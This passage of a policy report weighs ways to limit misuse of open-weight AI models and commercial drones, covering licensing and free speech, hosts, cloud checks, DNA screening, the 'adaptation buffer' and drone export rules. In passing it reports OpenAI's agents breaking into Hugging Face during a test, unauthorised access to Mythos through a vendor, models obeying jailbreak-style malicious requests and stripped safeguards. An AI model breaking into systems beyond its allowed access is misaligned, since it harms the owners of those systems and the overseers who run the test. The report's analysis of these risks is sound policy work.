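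*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists several of the report's twelve recommendations, including a bar on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure, and an "AI bill of materials" identifying the models inside a product. These rules would bind companies that want to obey the law. They respond to the chairs' worry about dependence on Beijing, which the foreword compares with the $5 billion programme to remove Huawei and ZTE equipment from American telephone networks.

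In its foreword, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) also reports that in September an American developer found that the newest open-weight model from Zhipu (Z.ai) could build complete cyber exploits about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Five months earlier, Anthropic had thought Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release. The chairs nevertheless want the United States to develop competitive open-weight models of its own. That would reduce dependence on China, but it would also give criminals another source of capable models unless American developers tested their models and held some back.

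China's government could stop its companies from publishing weights. Because it has not, Webster concludes that officials did not consider the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. Open release attracts foreign users and investors to Chinese companies, and it helps developers that have too few chips to serve many customers themselves. Webster doubts that Beijing will clamp down once open models help dissidents, as many outsiders expect, because people in China must verify their identity to get online and censors watch the main platforms. He thinks a cyber threat to Chinese interests could change officials' minds.

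China's 2023 rules on generative AI cover open and closed models, but Özcan and colleagues find that they focus on content control, intellectual property and users' rights and give less attention to dangerous abilities. So a Chinese developer has firm duties about what a chatbot may tell people in China, but much vaguer ones about what its published weights could help someone do elsewhere.

### Would a licence to publish violate free speech?

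In the United States, a law requiring permission to publish model weights would face a constitutional challenge. Under the First Amendment, courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which are rules that make people get official approval before they speak. The encryption cases of the 1990s raised the same issue for source code and ended without a final ruling.

Lawyers disagree about whether model weights are speech. Rozenshtein (2024) argues in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* that programmers use source code to express ideas to one another, whereas weights work mainly as instructions to a machine. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) similarly concludes that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. It also considers licensing systems modelled on the approval of aircraft designs,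 medicines and nuclear plants.

On the other side, an essay published by Lawfare argues that there is a strong case that language models are "pure speech", because their makers build them out of human expression. Courts would then apply strict scrutiny, which requires a government to show a compelling reason for a rule and use the least restrictive means. Barthold (2026) warns in *AI and the First Amendment* that if a model's outputs are not speech, the government may decide which answers an AI is allowed to give.

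Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* argues that it is odd to treat a chatbot's answer as a message from one person to another, since ChatGPT may name Paul as the best Beatle even if nobody at OpenAI thinks so. But the essay accepts that some AI laws could still be unconstitutional. A narrow rule against publishing models that give substantial help with biological weapons might survive even strict scrutiny. A rule requiring a licence for every large model would be much harder to defend if model weights are speech.

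Vagle proposes to build First Amendment protections into any licensing system without waiting for courts to settle the question. The Supreme Court set out the main protections in 1965 in *Freedman v. Maryland*, a case about a state board that licensed films. The censor must decide quickly or go to court, must bear the burden of proof, and must get a prompt ruling from a judge. Later cases also required clear standards, so that officials cannot refuse a licence arbitrarily. Applied to weights, these rules would mean a published list of dangerous abilities, a short deadline for testing and a quick appeal.

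The American review would fail most of these requirements if Congress made it mandatory without other changes, since its tests are classified and its framework is unpublished. Even a voluntary system can raise the same problem if companies fear retaliation. Londono (2026), in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, argues that the government's power to punish AI companies has few clear limits and so puts protected expression at risk. MacCarthy supports the review but calls it voluntary in name only, because officials could threaten export controls, as the Anthropic directive showed. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that officials may not coerce private companies into suppressing speech on the government's behalf.

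### Sites that host the files

Hosting sites are easier to regulate than millions of users because most downloads of well-known models come from a few of them. Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, hosts must let people report illegal content and deal with the reports, and national regulators can fine those that don't. But a capable general-purpose model is not illegal content in itself. American law generally protects websites from liability for what their users post, although it is unclear how far this protection covers model files.

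In *China's AI Is Spreading Fast. Here's How to Stop the Security Risks*, Fedasiuk (2026) wants the Commerce Department to treat model-hosting sites as part of the technology supply chain. The sites would have to document where models came from and scan them for known signs of tampering. By April 2025 the security company Protect AI had found about 352,000 suspicious files across 51,700 models on Hugging Face. Fedasiuk also wants Congress to extend software liability to the distribution of models.

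Most of these duties protect the person who downloads a model from the person who posted it. They would catch a file with a hidden back door but not a clean, powerful model that a criminal wants. To prevent misuse, a host would have to refuse models that fail a safety test, or remove copies whose safeguards someone has stripped. Such copies are often easy to find because the people who make them advertise that the safeguards are gone. Some users want them for ordinary reasons, though, such as writing violent fiction or testing a company's defences.

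Hosts can also act too late. In June 2022 Hugging Face disabled downloads of GPT-4chan, a model that a YouTuber had trained on posts from the forum 4chan. By then people had downloaded it more than a thousand times, and copies stayed available elsewhere. Fedasiuk notes that DeepSeek and Qwen models are on dozens of mirror sites.

### Cloud providers

The largest open-weight models need machines that few individuals own, so a group without them has to rent computing power. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud providers verify the identity of foreign customers, much as banks do, and report foreigners who train large models that could assist cyberattacks. The department would have enforced the rule and could have barred providers from serving particular customers. It had not finalised the rule when the Biden administration left office a year later.

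A customer check gives police a name to investigate and makes it harder for someone the provider has banned to return under a new account. It does not reveal what customers do, because a hacker running a finished model looks like a business using a few expensive chips, and providers generally promise not to look inside customers' machines. Training a large model is more visible because it occupies thousands of chips for weeks, but criminals who download a model do not need to train one.

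Fedasiuk would also require any model offered through an American cloud to reach a minimum score on standard safety tests. In the US government's tests, DeepSeek's R1 obeyed 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests that used common tricks, compared with 8 per cent for comparable American models, so the rule would shut out many Chinese models. It would work for models that the provider itself offers, but a customer who rents a bare machine can still upload any model, including one with its safeguards removed. To prevent that, providers would have to inspect private files, a far more intrusive duty. Customers can also turn to foreign clouds, pay with stolen cards, or buy time on computers that private owners rent out online.

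### Drone makers and DNA suppliers

Drone makers' duties come from aviation law. The United States and the European Union require many drones to broadcast their identity and position by radio while flying, which lets police trace a careless pilot. European rules also require most models on sale to warn pilots about restricted airspace. These duties were written for careless pilots, and a fighter can switch off the broadcast or ignore the warning. Some makers went further during wars. But in January 2025 DJI, the largest maker, replaced its block on flights over restricted areas in the United States with a warning that pilots can dismiss. It said that enforcing the airspace rules was a matter for the authorities.

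A group can get around a maker's restrictions by building drones from parts and running free flight-control software, so no single maker controls the finished machine. In December 2025 the US government restricted new foreign-made drone models and components. The House chairs think this came far too late, because American police forces, farmers and construction companies already widely used DJI's drones.

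DNA suppliers control a physical product. Biologists send them a genetic sequence, and they make the DNA and post it back. Someone could in principle order pieces of a dangerous virus this way. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, a voluntary group founded in 2009, compare orders with lists of dangerous sequences and check who is buying. Under a 2024 American framework, federally funded researchers were to buy only from suppliers that screen, and agencies could enforce this by withholding grants. In May 2025 Trump ordered officials to revise the framework within 90 days, but they missed the deadline. That December the European Commission proposed binding rules for the EU.

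Buyers can get around the screening. With the FBI's knowledge, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology disguised orders for harmless pieces of the 1918 influenza virus and sent them to 38 suppliers, 36 of which filled them. Microsoft researchers reported in 2025 that AI tools could redesign toxins so that screening software often missed them. Software makers then produced a patch that caught about 97 per cent of the versions most likely to work. Laboratories can also buy machines to make short pieces of DNA themselves.

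Even so, DNA comes closer to a working chokepoint than model weights do. Each customer has to place a new order, which the supplier can refuse, and any improvement in screening applies to later orders. Once a company has published a model's weights, it can no longer refuse users or screen them better. If an amateur does learn from an AI model how to assemble a virus, a DNA supplier may still be able to refuse to sell the material.

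### Will users simply move abroad?

Critics say strict duties on domestic companies would mainly burden honest users. Fedasiuk favours some duties but concedes that the most sophisticated attackers will move to platforms outside American reach. He warns that each extra requirement may push ordinary developers towards hosts with no screening, possibly in China. MacCarthy quotes the AI reporter Tony Peng, who argues that a ban would only stop legitimate American companies and researchers while bad actors abroad downloaded the weights anyway.

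MacCarthy replies that critics of gun control make the same argument, but that gun bans have still improved public safety. The comparison makes his case look stronger than it is, because seizing a gun leaves one fewer in circulation, while deleting a model leaves every other copy intact. His example of child sexual abuse images is closer, since those are also files that anyone can copy. Governments have not eliminated them, but legal duties on companies have kept them off mainstream services. A ban on a dangerous model could likewise push it into places that most companies and casual users avoid. He looks to cooperation with China to reach hosts and customers beyond American law.

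The value of this friction depends on who it is meant to stop. Fedasiuk wants to make attacks harder for casual attackers and establish who is accountable when a serious attack succeeds. A teenager who has to find a mirror site, rent a foreign server and work around a payment check may give up, but a criminal group that expects to make millions will not. A skilled person who gets past these obstacles can also sell the result to others. The critics' argument is therefore stronger against duties on hosts and cloud providers, which apply after copies exist, than against a duty on developers to test before publishing. If a developer keeps a model closed, nobody can download it from abroad, though another developer may later publish one as good.

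### The duties applied to the two cases

In the drone case, the maker's duties would help police more than they would hinder the group. If a drone crashed or was brought down by jamming, its serial number might lead investigators to the shop and, if the shop kept records, to the buyer. The group could avoid being traced by buying through friends or building its own drones. The site that hosts the target-recognition software has no reason to remove a tool that farmers and rescue teams use, though it could remove a version that someone had openly adapted for attacks.

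In the model case, the developer had the best chance to prevent the harm. A test on a stripped copy might have shown how well the model could break into networks, and a tiered release would then have kept the weights private while defenders repaired their software. The EU's Act would require such testing only if the model counted as a systemic risk, and the American review may not have covered an open model. After publication, the host could take down the stripped copy, but that would not remove the copy the hackers already have.

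The hackers might still need to rent a machine large enough to run the model. If the provider checked its customers' identities, the police could learn who paid for the server, as long as the name was real and the provider was in a country that would share it.

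## The view that access cannot be denied for long and societies should prepare

Duties on companies do the most good before a developer publishes a model, and sooner or later some developer somewhere publishes a comparable one. People who hold the fifth view start from there. They would use the time before a dangerous ability becomes common to repair software, watch for attacks, protect likely targets and prepare emergency services. Most of them accept some delay in access, but they complain that governments concentrate on the delay and neglect the preparation that would make it worthwhile.

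### Adapting to abilities that have already spread

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) gave this view its basic framework in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*. They contrast adaptation with "capability-modifying" measures, such as safeguards and staged release, which change what AI models can do or who can use them. Adaptation takes the spread of an ability as given and reduces the harm that follows. Climate policy is similarly divided between cutting emissions and preparing for the warming that happens anyway.

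"Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI" traces harm through five steps: someone develops an AI capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, the use causes a first harm, and wider damage follows. Adaptation targets the last three. The paper's example is a criminal who uses AI to write spear-phishing emails, which are tailored to trick a particular person. A company can make the attack harder to attempt by keeping its employees' contact details private. It can make the attack less likely to succeed by training staff, flagging suspicious messages and letting very few people open sensitive files. It can also limit the damage if the attack succeeds, for instance by planting false documents among the real ones.

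Defences such as filters for fraudulent email work whether the criminal used a downloaded model, a closed one or no AI at all, and whichever country the criminal lives in.

Bernardi and colleagues expect adaptation to matter more as training gets cheaper. The computing for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, cost an estimated 4.6 million dollars or more. Two years later, the company Mosaic offered the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing than GPT-3. Controlling every model above a fixed level could eventually mean supervising private individuals.

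### The adaptation buffer

Helen Toner, a Georgetown University researcher and former OpenAI board member, applied similar reasoning to terrorists and criminals in 2025, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She was replying to *Superintelligence Strategy*, and she agrees with it that AI may make it much easier to attack a power grid or release a new pathogen, that some people will try, and that one success could kill thousands or even millions. She disagrees that the only answer is to indefinitely keep such people from getting capable models.

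Toner distinguishes the frontier of AI from any fixed level of ability. A government can track how fast the best models are improving by watching the few most expensive training runs. Guarding against a particular ability, such as helping a novice to engineer smallpox, is harder because any computing limit would have to keep falling. Toner writes that a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a good gaming laptop a couple of years later. She compares this to a world where a small nuclear bomb took less and less uranium, until inspectors had to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

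She calls the gap between the best models and the widely available ones an "adaptation buffer". During this time, defenders know what bad actors will soon be able to do and can prepare. Suppose a developer discovers in January that its unreleased model can break into a common type of network, and downloadable models catch up in October. Defenders have nine months to prepare if they hear about it in January, but six if they hear only when the model goes on sale in April.

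Governments and companies can therefore lengthen the buffer by detecting abilities earlier and by delaying the date when everyone gets them. Uplift trials, which test how much a model helps people with a dangerous task, can help with detection. Toner approves of companies keeping the newest models private while open equivalents follow months or years later, and she doesn't mind if people call that non-proliferation.

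For cybersecurity, she suggests training the operators of critical infrastructure, putting the newest AI into defensive software before attackers have the same abilities, and planning for recovery from large attacks. For biology, she suggests screening DNA orders, monitoring disease, stockpiling protective equipment and developing vaccines that work against many strains. She stresses that she is not an expert in either field and that these suggestions are a sketch. In 2025 she thought the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens, because OpenAI had reported that its models were close to being able to do this.

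AI companies put something like the buffer into practice in 2026. Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave Mythos to 11 founding partners, including Apple and Microsoft, and 40 other organisations so that they could repair important software first. OpenAI runs a similar programme, Trusted Access for Cyber. Just Security reported that at least one group had already gained unauthorised access to Mythos through one of Anthropic's vendors, so even closely guarded early access can be breached. In October OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* called the present "a defender's window", a limited opportunity before advanced hacking abilities spread.

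Governments have begun to talk in similar terms. In June the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI was making cyber threats faster and more sophisticated. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) took this to mean the agencies no longer think they can keep powerful hacking abilities in friendly hands.

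### Many defences instead of one chokepoint

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further than Toner in rejecting non-proliferation. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI with earlier general-purpose technologies and argue that the main defences against misuse must lie outside the model. Whether a request is harmful often depends on facts the model doesn't have. The same request for a persuasive email may come from a marketer or a fraudster, so blocking all such requests harms honest users and allowing them helps criminals. Email filters, secure browsers and operating systems catch the fraud later, when more evidence is available.

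Supporters of this view add that a policy of denying access can fail all at once. If a government relies on keeping a few models secret, a single theft or cheaper training method defeats the policy, and a country that has neglected its other defences suffers more. A market with very few models also creates shared weaknesses, like the flaws that let worms spread among the many computers running Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

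In May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan returned to the argument in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. Thompson had argued that unusual powers to restrict what companies sell are justified because AI develops abilities that surprise even its makers. Kapoor and Narayanan answered that export controls and similar measures gain "at most a few months", and that anything stricter would require the government to license models and restrict open weights. They pointed to fuzzers, programs that find flaws by feeding software huge numbers of odd inputs. Fuzzers have been better than people at finding flaws for years and anyone can download them, yet they came to be used mainly for defence, partly because defenders have better access to the systems they test.

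Kapoor and Narayanan admitted that earlier transitions were painful, and that teenagers brought down leading shopping sites in the early years of the web. By September, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face during a test, they were more worried. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) wrote that they had underestimated how quickly AI could improve at hacking. They now think it plausible that AI will upset the balance between attackers and defenders, and they call for urgent action, still mostly through better defences and better control of AI agents inside companies.

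### Open release as a defence

Some supporters of open models make the stronger claim that restriction itself makes people less safe. The security researcher Joshua Saxe argues in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (2026) that defenders outnumber attackers, have far more computing power and can check their own software before releasing it. He also thinks defenders have more to gain from AI, because a skilled team of attackers can already break into almost any organisation without it. A rule that keeps the best tools from everyone would therefore hurt defenders more than attackers.

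Saxe expects attackers to avoid closed models because the companies that run them watch for abuse, and he says attackers can make open models more useful by removing their safeguards and training them further. These points support wide access to monitored closed models, which he also wants, but they weaken his case for American open releases. That case depends more on the assumption that foreign developers will publish the weights of comparable models anyway.

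Open weights can also help defenders by allowing privacy and outside scrutiny. A hospital can use an open model to check its own network without sharing details of its security with another company. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that under non-proliferation, only a few companies' employees would have the deep access that safety research needs.

Restriction also affects who holds power. In *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power*, the Stimson Center accepts that keeping out malicious actors may be part of the solution, but calls the current restrictions excessive and probably bad for security in the long run. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, makes the argument for poorer countries, citing research that found public cloud data centres in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the graphics chips used for AI. Most governments cannot train a leading model, so they can either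 adapt an open one or send their data to a foreign company.

Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, expects strict limits on open models to push people towards unofficial tools and less regulated providers, where officials see less of what happens. He wants safeguards built into the chips that run the models and an international body comparable to the IAEA, and he does not conclude that developers should publish everything without conditions. His proposals would bring back some of the inspection problems of a treaty on chips.

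### Harms that nobody can absorb

A company can recover from many break-ins, but no emergency plan can undo the deaths from an engineered pandemic. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) gives NotPetya and the COVID-19 pandemic as examples of harm that spreads by itself. NotPetya, malware released in 2017, cost an estimated 10 billion dollars, and the pandemic cost more than 10 trillion. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* notes that AI developers and government testing institutes now treat a major cyber, biological or chemical attack as a credible concern. Critics conclude that governments should prevent access for as long as they can where a single failure could be catastrophic.

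Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a would-be bioterrorist still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and that governments can act on each of these. DNA suppliers can refuse suspicious orders, and trusted experts can try to get past the controls to find gaps. These measures would also hinder an attacker who learned everything from books. The reply is persuasive about materials and equipment but less so about skill, since a capable model might teach some of it.

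Toner concedes that she does not "particularly like our chances" if several dangerous abilities arrive within a few years, along with economic and political upheaval. Even a single ability could spread too soon if someone found a technique that suddenly made models already in circulation much better at hacking. She still thinks using the buffer well is better than trying to close off access permanently.

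How much delay is worth imposing depends on how long the defence takes to develop. Engineers can often write a software fix in days, but a new vaccine or an antiviral drug that works against many viruses may take years. This is a good reason to hold back models with dangerous biological abilities for longer than models that are merely good at finding bugs, but it does not show that anyone can hold them back indefinitely. The Federation of American Scientists recommends planning for prevention to fail, but warns against using resilience as an excuse to tolerate hazards that governments could stop earlier.

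### Who pays for the defence

Building resilience spreads costs over everyone who might be attacked, while a rule on developers puts them on a few rich companies that profit from AI. Kapoor and Narayanan list schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies among the institutions with weak defences. These organisations did not create the risk, and they often run old equipment with few security staff. The Federation of American Scientists adds that civilians are especially exposed to disrupted infrastructure, and that some countries can invest much less in AI than others.

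Holders of the fifth view answer that governments should pay. Kapoor and Narayanan want AI-assisted security testing for schools, hospitals and small businesses, and rewards for people who report flaws in those organizations' systems. They describe Glasswing and OpenAI's grants to defenders as important but insufficient. Narayanan and Kapoor also suggest taxing AI companies to support the arts and journalism, and a similar tax could fund security for hospitals.

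Paying for defence also requires a government that can organise it. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that American policymaking is slow, that many agencies would have to cooperate, and that ordering one company to act is much easier. They think this explains why resilience gets so little attention, and they want governments to get better at ordinary policy. These difficulties also seriously weaken their case, because a government that cannot carry out a long repair programme may still be able to delay a release.

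### Whether attackers adopt faster

*Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), identifies the central risk as attackers having stronger incentives to automate and fewer obstacles than defenders. Casey Ellis, a security specialist, illustrates the same point in *Offense Scales with Compute. Defense Scales with Committees* (2026). In his example, airports still run Windows XP machines because some essential program depends on software older than the iPhone. Meanwhile, an attacker with an AI pipeline can build and test "n-day" exploits, which use flaws that are already public, and launch them against tens of thousands of targets without needing a budget or a committee's approval.

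Ellis's example shows why finishing a repair is only part of the work. When a software company publishes an update, attackers can study it to find the flaw it fixes, then use that flaw against customers who haven't installed the update. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* (2026), the best available evidence, reports that Mythos and other new models have sped up the discovery of flaws more than their repair.

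This is awkward for Narayanan and Kapoor, who argue elsewhere that AI will change the economy slowly because organisations take a long time to adopt it. A hospital that needs years to adopt AI for its paperwork will probably be slow to adopt it for security as well. They acknowledge that attackers can skip the slow adoption process, and their change of view in September suggests they take the problem seriously.

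Saxe replies that defenders have a strong motive to hurry because they are already losing, and that attackers have had AI tools for deceiving people for several years without transforming their operations. But he wrote in July, before what the industry called "Black October", a run of disclosures of serious software flaws. At the end of October, Nathan Lambert, a researcher who has defended open models, asked in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026) whether he had misjudged the danger. He took reports of overstretched emergency teams as a sign that "the system" was working, since more people and money were going into repairs.

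Research has not settled whether attackers or defenders will gain more from AI in the end. A literature review, *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), found nine arguments for an advantage to attackers and nine for an advantage to defenders. The answer may well differ between a bank with hundreds of engineers and a village water company. Even if defenders win eventually, the transition could be damaging, which strengthens the case for a longer buffer.

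### What would remain of the existing regimes

People who favour resilience would keep much of the existing law. Bernardi and colleagues count a credible threat of punishment as a form of adaptation because it discourages dangerous uses, and they recommend international agreements to detect and prosecute cyberterrorists. The same reasoning supports continuing war crimes trials. Narayanan and Kapoor support restrictions on dangerous materials and equipment, so the chemical and biological weapons treaties and Resolution 1540 would still be needed.

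Toner would keep chip controls to limit how many organisations can train the most advanced models, which she considers realistic, but she thinks they are useless for stopping someone from stacking eight graphics cards in a basement. She is also open to using chips with built-in reporting features to verify agreements between the United States and China. Kapoor and Narayanan call chip controls a modest measure on which reasonable people can disagree.

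The main disagreement is over companies that publish model weights. Toner welcomes a delay, and the Federation of American Scientists recommends giving vetted defenders early access and regularly reviewing when to lift the restriction. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that limited access may help in the short run, and think voluntary testing before release could give defenders more time. They oppose a licensing system and would let open models spread, but recommend being ready to change course if AI develops differently than they expect. Özcan and colleagues argue that openness can undermine safety when nobody can monitor misuse and respond to it.

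### Preparation applied to the two cases

In the drone case the buffer has mostly run out, because shops sell the drones and the target-recognition software is free. A government can still install drone detectors at likely targets, hang nets over entrances and busy roads, move fuel stores away from houses and train hospitals to treat blast injuries. Jamming would stop many piloted drones but not one that finds its own target, so the software weakens one of the cheaper defences. Nets and walls work against both kinds of drone, but the group can look for a road without a net, and a poor state fighting an insurgency cannot cover every road. Remote villages would probably remain the least protected.

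Preparation helps more in the model case. If a closed model showed the same hacking ability some months earlier, software makers could use it to find and repair the flaws that the group would later exploit. A company that installed the repairs, required a second proof of identity at login and kept its most sensitive systems separate would be much harder to rob. These measures would help even if the developer had never heard of the hackers and they lived in several countries.

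The hackers would then look for easier victims, such as a small firm that had put off its updates. Good backups would let that firm restore its files without paying a ransom, but the hackers would still have any customer records they had copied.

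## Did controls keep commercial drones from armed groups?

Commercial drones are the best available test of whether governments can keep a dual-use product from armed groups. Fighters have used them for about ten years, several organisations count the attacks, and both governments and manufacturers have tried to restrict supply. But international rules do not cover most of the market.

### Four sets of rules and one hobby drone

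The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) is an understanding that seven governments reached in 1987 and 35 now follow. Its founders wanted to stop the spread of missiles that could carry a nuclear warhead. They set thresholds of a 500-kilogram payload, roughly the weight of a simple warhead, and a 300-kilometre range, a distance that matters even in a small region. A drone that can carry that load that far is in Category I, and BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs* describe a strong presumption that officials will refuse to license it. A drone that can fly that far but not with that load is in Category II, which officials judge case by case. The regime also lists drones that can spray from a tank of more than 20 litres, because someone could fill the tank with a chemical or biological agent.

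MTCR's *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex* (2024) defines range as the farthest one-way distance an aircraft can fly in still air, regardless of how far its radio link reaches. A maker therefore cannot avoid the rule by selling a long-range aircraft with a weak transmitter.

The Wassenaar Arrangement's controls on drones depend on how long they can stay in the air. The American version, as printed in the Federal Register (2026), covers civilian drones designed to fly beyond the operator's sight if they can stay up for at least an hour, or for at least 30 minutes if they can also take off and fly steadily in gusts of 46.3 kilometres an hour. In January 2026 BIS stopped requiring licences to export drones in the 30-minute category to most Wassenaar members, because foreign companies already sell so many similar ones. It expected the whole reform to reduce licence applications by only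 30 a year.

The Arms Trade Treaty of 2013 covers weapons by type and sets no performance figures. Its eight categories are battle tanks, armoured combat vehicles, large-calibre artillery, combat aircraft, attack helicopters, warships, missiles with their launchers, and small arms and light weapons. Members must refuse an export if they know the buyer would use the weapons for genocide or attacks on civilians. More than 110 states have joined, but Russia has not, and the United States signed without ratifying. Governments generally treat a large military drone that fires missiles as a combat aircraft, but a camera drone fits none of the categories. Ginn suggests borrowing from the UN protocol on firearms, which requires states to outlaw illicit manufacture and trafficking. An equivalent for drones would also have to cover illegal modification and tampering with digital identifiers.

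The Security Council passed Resolution 2370 in August 2017, after Islamic State had spent months bombing Iraqi soldiers from hobby drones. It condemned the flow of weapons, including drones and their components, to Islamic State, al-Qaida and their affiliates, and encouraged governments to break up the networks that procure them. The resolution has no technical threshold, so it can cover even a toy drone if the recipient is a terrorist. But a shopkeeper rarely knows whether a buyer is a terrorist, and many armed groups are not on any UN terrorism list.

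DJI's Mavic 3, a folding camera drone released in November 2021, shows how these rules apply to an ordinary product. DJI lists its weight as 895 grams, its flight time in still air as 46 minutes, its maximum distance as 30 kilometres and its wind resistance as 12 metres a second (43.2 kilometres an hour). DJI lists no payload capacity, but soldiers have hung grenades weighing a few hundred grams from it.

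| Rule | What it covers | Mavic 3 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTCR Category I | 300 km with a 500 kg load | 30 km, with a load of well under 5 kg | Not covered |
| MTCR Category II | 300 km with any load | 30 km | Not covered |
| MTCR spraying clause | Spray tank over 20 litres | No tank | Not covered |
| Wassenaar, long endurance | One hour or more | 46 minutes | Not covered |
| Wassenaar, shorter endurance | 30 minutes or more, and gusts of 46.3 km/h | 46 minutes, 43.2 km/h | Not covered, by about 3 km/h |
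| Arms Trade Treaty | Eight types of weapon | Camera drone | Not covered |
| Resolution 2370 | Any drone on its way to listed terrorists | Depends on the buyer | Covered if someone finds out |

The Wassenaar result is close and open to dispute, because DJI quotes a wind speed and the rule refers to gusts. The result makes little difference, though, because DJI exports from China, which is outside the Arrangement. Resolution 1540 does not apply, because the Mavic was not designed to deliver weapons of mass destruction. DJI's Agras T40, a crop sprayer with a 40-litre tank, does cross the MTCR's spraying threshold, so it can need a licence even though the model that soldiers use to drop grenades does not.

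Endurance is also a poor measure of the danger from first-person-view drones that fighters crash into their targets. Many fly for less than half an hour, and the pilot needs only a few minutes.

### How the counts are made

Most of the figures on drone attacks come from Armed Conflict Location & Event Data (ACLED), a monitoring organisation that codes reports of violence worldwide. A methodological note in ACLED's *The war from the sky* (2025) explains that several strikes on one place on one day count as a single event, and that strikes during a ground battle are counted as part of the battle. Its totals are therefore lower than the number of drones launched, especially where fighting is heavy.

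Just Security's *Drones are Changing How Wars Harm Civilians* (2025) reports that the Center for Civilians in Conflict used ACLED's data to estimate 4,525 drone attacks worldwide in 2023 and 19,704 in 2024. These totals include attacks by armies, and the war in Ukraine accounts for much of the growth. Insecurity Insight, which tracks threats to aid work, recorded fewer than ten drone incidents a year affecting health care or aid until 2022, then 84 in 2023 and 308 in 2024.

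*Non-state armed groups in the sky* (Clausen, 2024) is the source of the widely repeated figure that more than 65 armed groups have drones. It counted non-state actors known to possess them. ACLED's *What's driving conflict today?* (2025) counted 469 groups that had used drones in an attack at least once in the previous five years, 58 of them for the first time in 2025. The difference between the two totals does not measure growth, because the researchers counted different things. ACLED includes militias, gangs and cartels, and a database can list the many local units of Myanmar's resistance separately. The 58 first-time users are better evidence of how fast drone attacks are spreading.

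### Islamic State, Ukraine and the Houthis

In *Drones and Violent Nonstate Actors in Africa*, the Africa Center for Strategic Studies says it believes a violent nonstate group first used an armed drone in battle in late 2016, when Islamic State was defending Mosul in northern Iraq. The drone had a range of about a mile and a half. By early 2017 the group had a dedicated drone unit and was dropping small bombs from quadcopters. Don Rassler of West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, who later studied the programme, estimated that it carried out 60 to 100 bombing attacks a month that year. The head of US Special Operations Command said the Iraqi advance nearly stopped one day because some 70 drones were in the air.

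Rassler also found that Islamic State had bought drones and parts from at least 16 companies in at least seven countries, partly through firms run by a Bangladeshi engineer who had studied in Britain. An American air strike killed the engineer in December 2015, more than a year before the attacks peaked. The attacks dropped off in late 2017, after the group had lost Mosul and Raqqa, along with its workshops there.

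Drone use grew to a new scale after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Both armies bought camera drones from shops and then began to build their own attack drones by the million. Goxho's *No Monopoly Left* (2026) describes these as disposable munitions that two fully mobilised armies use up as fast as artillery shells. The UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine attributes 577 civilian deaths and 3,288 injuries in 2025 to short-range drones, up from 226 deaths and 1,528 injuries in 2024 (*2025 deadliest year for civilians in Ukraine since 2022*, 2026).

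UN monitors verify each casualty they include, so their totals are minimums. The UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine's *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict* (2026) attributes 68 civilian deaths and 380 injuries in October 2026 to short-range drones, 19 per cent of that month's casualties. Russian authorities had announced many more people killed and injured by weapons of all kinds in occupied territory and in Russia. The mission could not check most of those claims because it has no access to those areas.

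Some of these attacks were deliberate. Human Rights Watch documented Russian pilots in the city of Kherson using commercial quadcopters to drop explosives on cyclists, pedestrians and bus passengers. Belkis Wille, who published the research, told Swissinfo's *Warfare rewired* that there was nothing wrong with the law and the issue was enforcement. Her example supports that view, since the law already forbids attacks on civilians and the pilots served in a state army with a chain of command.

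The Houthis, the movement that controls much of northern Yemen, relied much more on a foreign government. The Security Council banned arms supplies to them in 2015, but UN investigators who examined captured drones found designs that closely matched Iranian ones, along with commercial parts such as small engines for model aircraft. Iran denies arming the group. The longest-range Houthi drones can fly more than 1,000 kilometres, well past the MTCR's range threshold, but Iran has never joined the regime. Houthi attacks killed three people in Abu Dhabi in January 2022 and one in Tel Aviv in July 2024. From November 2023 the Houthis also attacked more than 100 merchant ships with drones and missiles. ADF Magazine, which US Africa Command publishes, reports that al-Shabaab and Islamic State's Somali branch are now working with the Houthis to develop drones.

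### Sudan and the Sahel

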